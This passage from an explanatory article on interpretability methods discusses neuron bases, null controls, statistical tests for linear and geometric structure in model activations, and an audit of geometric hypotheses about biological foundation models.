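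Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid part of this difficulty by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

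Neurons are also useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

Knowing what individual neurons do may leave most of a model's computation unexplained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse units whose activity people can summarise briefly and predict. In their test, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open-weight models. In the Gemma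 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted in the news report, says that less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models is understood. This is compatible with Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent, because describing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

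Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features because the network itself computes with them. They don't come from a reconstruction objective, and a researcher can't change them by choosing a different dictionary size. But what each neuron represents still depends on the network's size. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car and the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds, much as SAE features split in a larger dictionary.

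Like an SAE feature, a neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its current strength, to the activation, so it can move the activation only along a line. Representing a position on a circle therefore takes several neurons, and describing them one at a time can hide the circle, as it can with SAE features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circles that Feucht and colleagues found for addition depended mostly on 28 neurons.

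## Which controls rule out which explanations

A circle, a tree or a set of clusters can come from the method, the training text or the network's own computation, and no single control separates all three. A control keeps some properties of the original experiment and destroys others. A result that survives didn't depend on the destroyed properties, while one that disappears depended on at least one of them, though not necessarily the one that interested the researcher. For example, Park and colleagues' random-parent control removed the hierarchy along with every other similarity between the two category vectors.

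In the table, a control rules out an error only if the real result clearly beats the control. If the control is a rival form, the claimed form must fit better, and if it is an intervention, the model's output must change as the claim predicts.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Can exclude | Cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Activations | Link between labels and inputs | A method that fits any labels | Shortcuts, inheritance, a wrong form |
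| Shuffled embeddings | The set of vectors, with its variances and angles | Which word has which vector | Structure from whitening or high dimension | Inheritance from word counts |
| Untrained weights | Architecture, inputs, real labels | Everything the network learned | Properties readable without training | Inheritance, because training brings in the statistics of the text |
| Random dictionary | Trained activations, number of features | Learned directions | Scores that arbitrary directions also earn | A wrong form, because both dictionaries use fixed directions |
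| Surrogate matched to data statistics | Chosen statistics, such as pair counts | All other regularities | Inheritance from those statistics | Inheritance from other statistics |
| Rival form | Activations and labels | The assumed arrangement | Distortion of a form on the list | Distortion of a form missing from the list |
| Intervention | The rest of the activation | The current value of one part | Structure that the network ignores | A simpler form within the same part |

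The controls in these rows test different things, so one cannot replace another. A probe with high selectivity may still read a property that can also be read from an untrained network, and reverse predictivity may show that the property accounts for little of the activation. Comparison with a dictionary of frozen random directions tests whether a score means anything, but not whether the features have the right form. A circle fitted freely to seven weekday averages fails the control in the first row, because it fits just as well when the order of the days is scrambled.

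### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain where the signal appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5 per cent cutoff, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

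*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates false findings using a BERT with random weights, in which some components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests removes these correlations. Other false findings survive the correction because their effects are large relative to chance, and only a comparison with random networks reveals them.

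The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong. The researcher first states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible and how to measure a wrong answer. Each explanation e then has a risk,

risk(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)],

where E is the average over the chosen questions q and D measures the discrepancy. For a linear probe, the questions are the labels of inputs, the admissible explanations are linear maps, and D is the classification error. If even the best linear map has a high risk, the linear form is inadequate for those questions.

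The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on B null networks, such as copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + the number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is low enough for a single test at a cutoff of 0.05, but a researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the cutoff by 12 needs at least 239 null networks.

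Statistical significance doesn't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well. The same work gives the example of a small system whose input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we switch off B by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so A seems to produce the output. If we switch off A instead, B seems to produce it. "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all predict the output perfectly, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us choose between the first two, because swapping A and B changes nothing.

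A different test can distinguish explanations that fit the existing results equally well. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1. This rules out "B alone", which predicts 0. The corresponding test for B rules out "A alone", leaving "both". Concept forms can also fit the same results equally well. For example, a linear classifier could identify the weekdays whether their structure is a line, a circle or separate categories. Comparing the distances between the days would distinguish these forms, but running more null networks would not, because all three forms would outperform them.

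Researchers using this framework still have to choose the questions and the null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a researcher can still pick a task on which a favoured explanation performs best, and asks only that the choice be visible to readers. Interventions need the same care, because flexible methods for matching a network to an algorithm also succeeded on random networks in work the paper cites.

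### Statistical tests of linearity

Lee and colleagues discuss two studies that treat linearity as a statistical hypothesis. Lee and colleagues object that a null model needs assumptions of its own. A researcher testing for linear structure has to specify what activations would look like without it. Activations can be non-linear in many ways, and rejecting one leaves the others open.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether a sentence's embedding is a sum of vectors for the concepts the sentence mentions. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, labelled with concepts such as location or film genre, and averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the remaining combinations, and predicted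 the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. For the control, they shuffled which combination went with which embedding.

The table gives the cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the actual embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction.

| Model | Cosine, real / shuffled | In the nearest five, real / shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 / 0.487 | 59% / 4% |
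| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 / 0.494 | 57% / 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 / 0.815 | 52% / 5% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 / 0.988 | 44% / not reported |
| BERT, 2 million training steps | 0.954 / 0.909 | 48% / not reported |

The untrained BERT has the highest cosine, but this is uninformative because its sentence embeddings are almost identical, so any prediction is close to all of them, as the shuffled control shows. Guo and colleagues conclude that additive structure emerges during training, but the last column gives that conclusion little support. Guessing would put the right embedding among the nearest five about 6 per cent of the time. With the untrained network it is there 44 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the trained one. Shared words in similar requests are probably enough to explain the untrained network's result.

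Beating shuffled data also doesn't establish that a relation is linear. A straight line fitted to the squares of the numbers 0 to 9 explains 93 per cent of their variance. Of the 3.6 million ways to order those squares, only the correct order and its reverse give a fit this good. A shuffle test would therefore strongly reject the hypothesis of no relation, even though the relation is a curve.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem that a network trained to classify will represent the factors behind its data linearly if each class's factors scatter around a central point on a sphere in a particular bell-shaped pattern. In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations recovered the factors with an R² of 0.998. With a different scatter, the R² was 0.854 in one case and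 0.996 in another. The R² fell to 0.655 when the pattern was right but the classes were very tightly concentrated.

The researchers then tested two image classifiers on photographs that people had labelled for factors such as brightness and shape. Linear probes predicted most factors significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, even after the researchers divided the significance cutoff by 85 to correct for multiple comparisons. But probes trained on untrained networks, and even on raw pixels, could also predict whether an image was unusually dark or bright. For those factors, performing significantly better than chance is not evidence that training produced a linear representation.

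Lee and colleagues are right about what follows from rejecting a null model, but their complaint about assumptions applies to some tests more than others. Shuffling the concept labels requires no assumption about how embeddings are distributed. Reizinger and colleagues assume a bell-shaped scatter in their theorem, but the test on photographs doesn't use that assumption. The weakness in both cases is that the null model is too easy to reject.

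### An audit of 141 hypotheses

Stricter null models can remove most of an impressive set of findings. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, examined scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. They represent genes as vectors, much as language models represent words. Over 52 rounds, an AI system proposed and tested 141 geometric hypotheses, such as whether the gene vectors form loops, and used the results to choose what to test next.

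Many tests evaluated whether a geometric measurement helped to identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. The score was the increase in the probability of ranking such a pair above an unrelated one. For at least 15 hypotheses, the score exceeded 0.03 but the result failed strict controls. One measurement of curvature had a positive score in all 24 tests, with an average of 0.079, but passed the controls in none of the 6 combinations of tissue and data split. Both counts can be correct because passing requires a score higher than 95 per cent of those from the null model, which can be well above zero.

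About 40 of the 141 hypotheses gave results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 beat every null model at once. If all 141 had been false and independent, about seven would have passed a single 5 per cent test by luck. The 27 are therefore hard to dismiss entirely as luck, although the tests weren't independent because the AI system kept building on its earlier successes.

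Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other. To control for this, Kendiukhov shuffled the regulation labels only among gene pairs with similar levels of joint activity. With this control, the benefit of measuring distance by random walks between neighbouring genes fell from 0.017 to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets.

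The same concern applies to the result that Kendiukhov considers strongest, the agreement between the two models. After alignment, a gene's vector in one model picked out the same gene in the other 72 per cent of the time. This agreement is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. But both models learned from gene activity, and we would also expect them to agree if they had both inherited simple statistics from that data.

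A control can also be too strict. The gene vectors had more loops than shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for the other two datasets. When the null model instead joined each gene to its nearest neighbours and rewired those links at random, none of the 24 tests were significant. But random rewiring also creates loops. Suppose 12 points lie around a circle and each is joined to the two nearest points on either side. Triangles fill every gap except one large loop in the middle. Rewiring the links breaks most of the triangles and usually leaves several open loops, so a perfect circle could fail this control. Failing it shows that the loops are no more numerous than in a rewired network, but doesn't show that they are absent.

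The most robust result came from combining clusters of gene vectors with a database of which genes activate or repress others. This raised the score by 0.094 and beat the null models in all 22 tests, though the database may explain part of the improvement. Adding further biological annotations raised the score by as much as 0.134, but none of the nine combinations of tissue and data split then held up against the null models. A larger raw effect can be weaker evidence if the added information also raises the null model's score.

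### The best form on a short list

None of these null models tests for distortion. A circle can easily fit the real data better than shuffled data even when the true form is a half circle, so the researcher also has to fit a half circle and compare the two shapes. Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, makes this comparison.

For dates of the year in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle scored 2.21 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. The half circle scored 2.04, the straight line 1.73 and separate clusters 0.46. A control with random labels shows that the method doesn't simply return whatever form it is given. A flat arrangement fitted to durations and starting dates in a smaller Llama model scored 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with random ones.

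The ranking of the forms is less secure than the comparison with random labels. In repeated splits of the data, the winner usually did about as well as the forms ranked second to fourth. Tiblias and colleagues separated them by resampling the data 500 times, but their test treats each resample as a new observation even though all of them reuse the same activations. With seven forms, the difference in average rank needed for significance falls from 1.27 with 50 repetitions to 0.40 with 500. With enough repetitions, a small but consistent lead will become significant, whether or not it would recur with new prompts.

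The top-ranked form can also fit badly. The circle ranked first for time of day in Llama-3.1-8B with a score of only 1.25, and the researchers could find no well-organised structure at that point in the prompt. A ranking also can't help if the labels don't distinguish the forms. On a task with only two answers, warm and cold, six of the seven forms had exactly the same score because two points have only one distance between them. The circle scored zero only because the labels were 0 and 1, which its formula places at the same point.

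The choice of examples may also favour a particular form. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best, with the step from days to weeks about as long as the step from months to years. Tiblias and colleagues point out that the durations in their prompts were spaced logarithmically, so the dataset may have produced the result. Researchers should therefore test the best-fitting form on values with a different spacing. They should report both how well it fits and its rank, since a form they didn't consider could still fit better.

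### Eight emotions in a circle

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model arranges eight emotions in a circle, in the order joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The evidence is a plot of each emotion's average activation on the first two principal components.

Eight points span at most seven dimensions. If the emotions were all equally far apart and formed no circle, their variance would be spread evenly over all seven, and the top two components would capture 2/7 of it, or about 29 per cent. A plot that captures 35 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a circle. A perfect circle would put 100 per cent of the variance in the plane.

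The order of the points is better evidence. Eight points can lie around a circle in 7!/2 = 2,520 orders, so an order that the researcher fixed in advance has a 1 in 2,520 chance of appearing by luck in a single plot. Seven components give 21 pairs to plot, which raises the chance of seeing that order in at least one plot to as much as 1 in 120. If the researcher also accepts any order with one pair of neighbours swapped, nine orders count as a success and the chance can reach 7.5 per cent. After a supervised fit, the order would be no evidence at all, as with the weekdays.

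Suppose the order appears in the first plot but in no untrained copy of the network. An artefact is then unlikely, but the circle may be inherited from word statistics in text. To test this, the researcher can count how often the eight emotion words occur near one another in ordinary text and build word vectors from those counts alone. If the same circle appears, the counts are enough to explain it. If it doesn't, counts of how often the emotion words occur near other words may still explain it, since "party" and "funeral" could order the emotions much as seasonal words order the months.

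To check for distortion, the researcher compares the circle with other structures using the full distances, not those in the plot. On a perfect circle of eight emotions, opposites are 2.6 times as far apart as neighbours. If the plotted plane holds 60 per cent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other five dimensions, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the emotions form partly a circle and partly separate categories.

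Two linear features, one for pleasantness and one for excitement, could also place these eight emotions around a ring. Testing milder emotions would help distinguish this explanation from a circular feature. If the activation for "slightly annoyed" lies between anger and the centre, points inside the ring also represent emotions, and two linear features describe the representation better than a circle does.

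The last control tests whether the model uses the circle. The researcher could move an activation from joy to sadness within the plane, early enough for later layers to respond, and check whether the model's replies become sad. Success would show that the model uses something in the plane, but the result would be the same if the model used eight separate states instead of a circle. A more informative experiment changes the pleasantness component and keeps the excitement component fixed. If the replies change just as much, the model relies on a straight direction for this task, even though the emotions form a circle.
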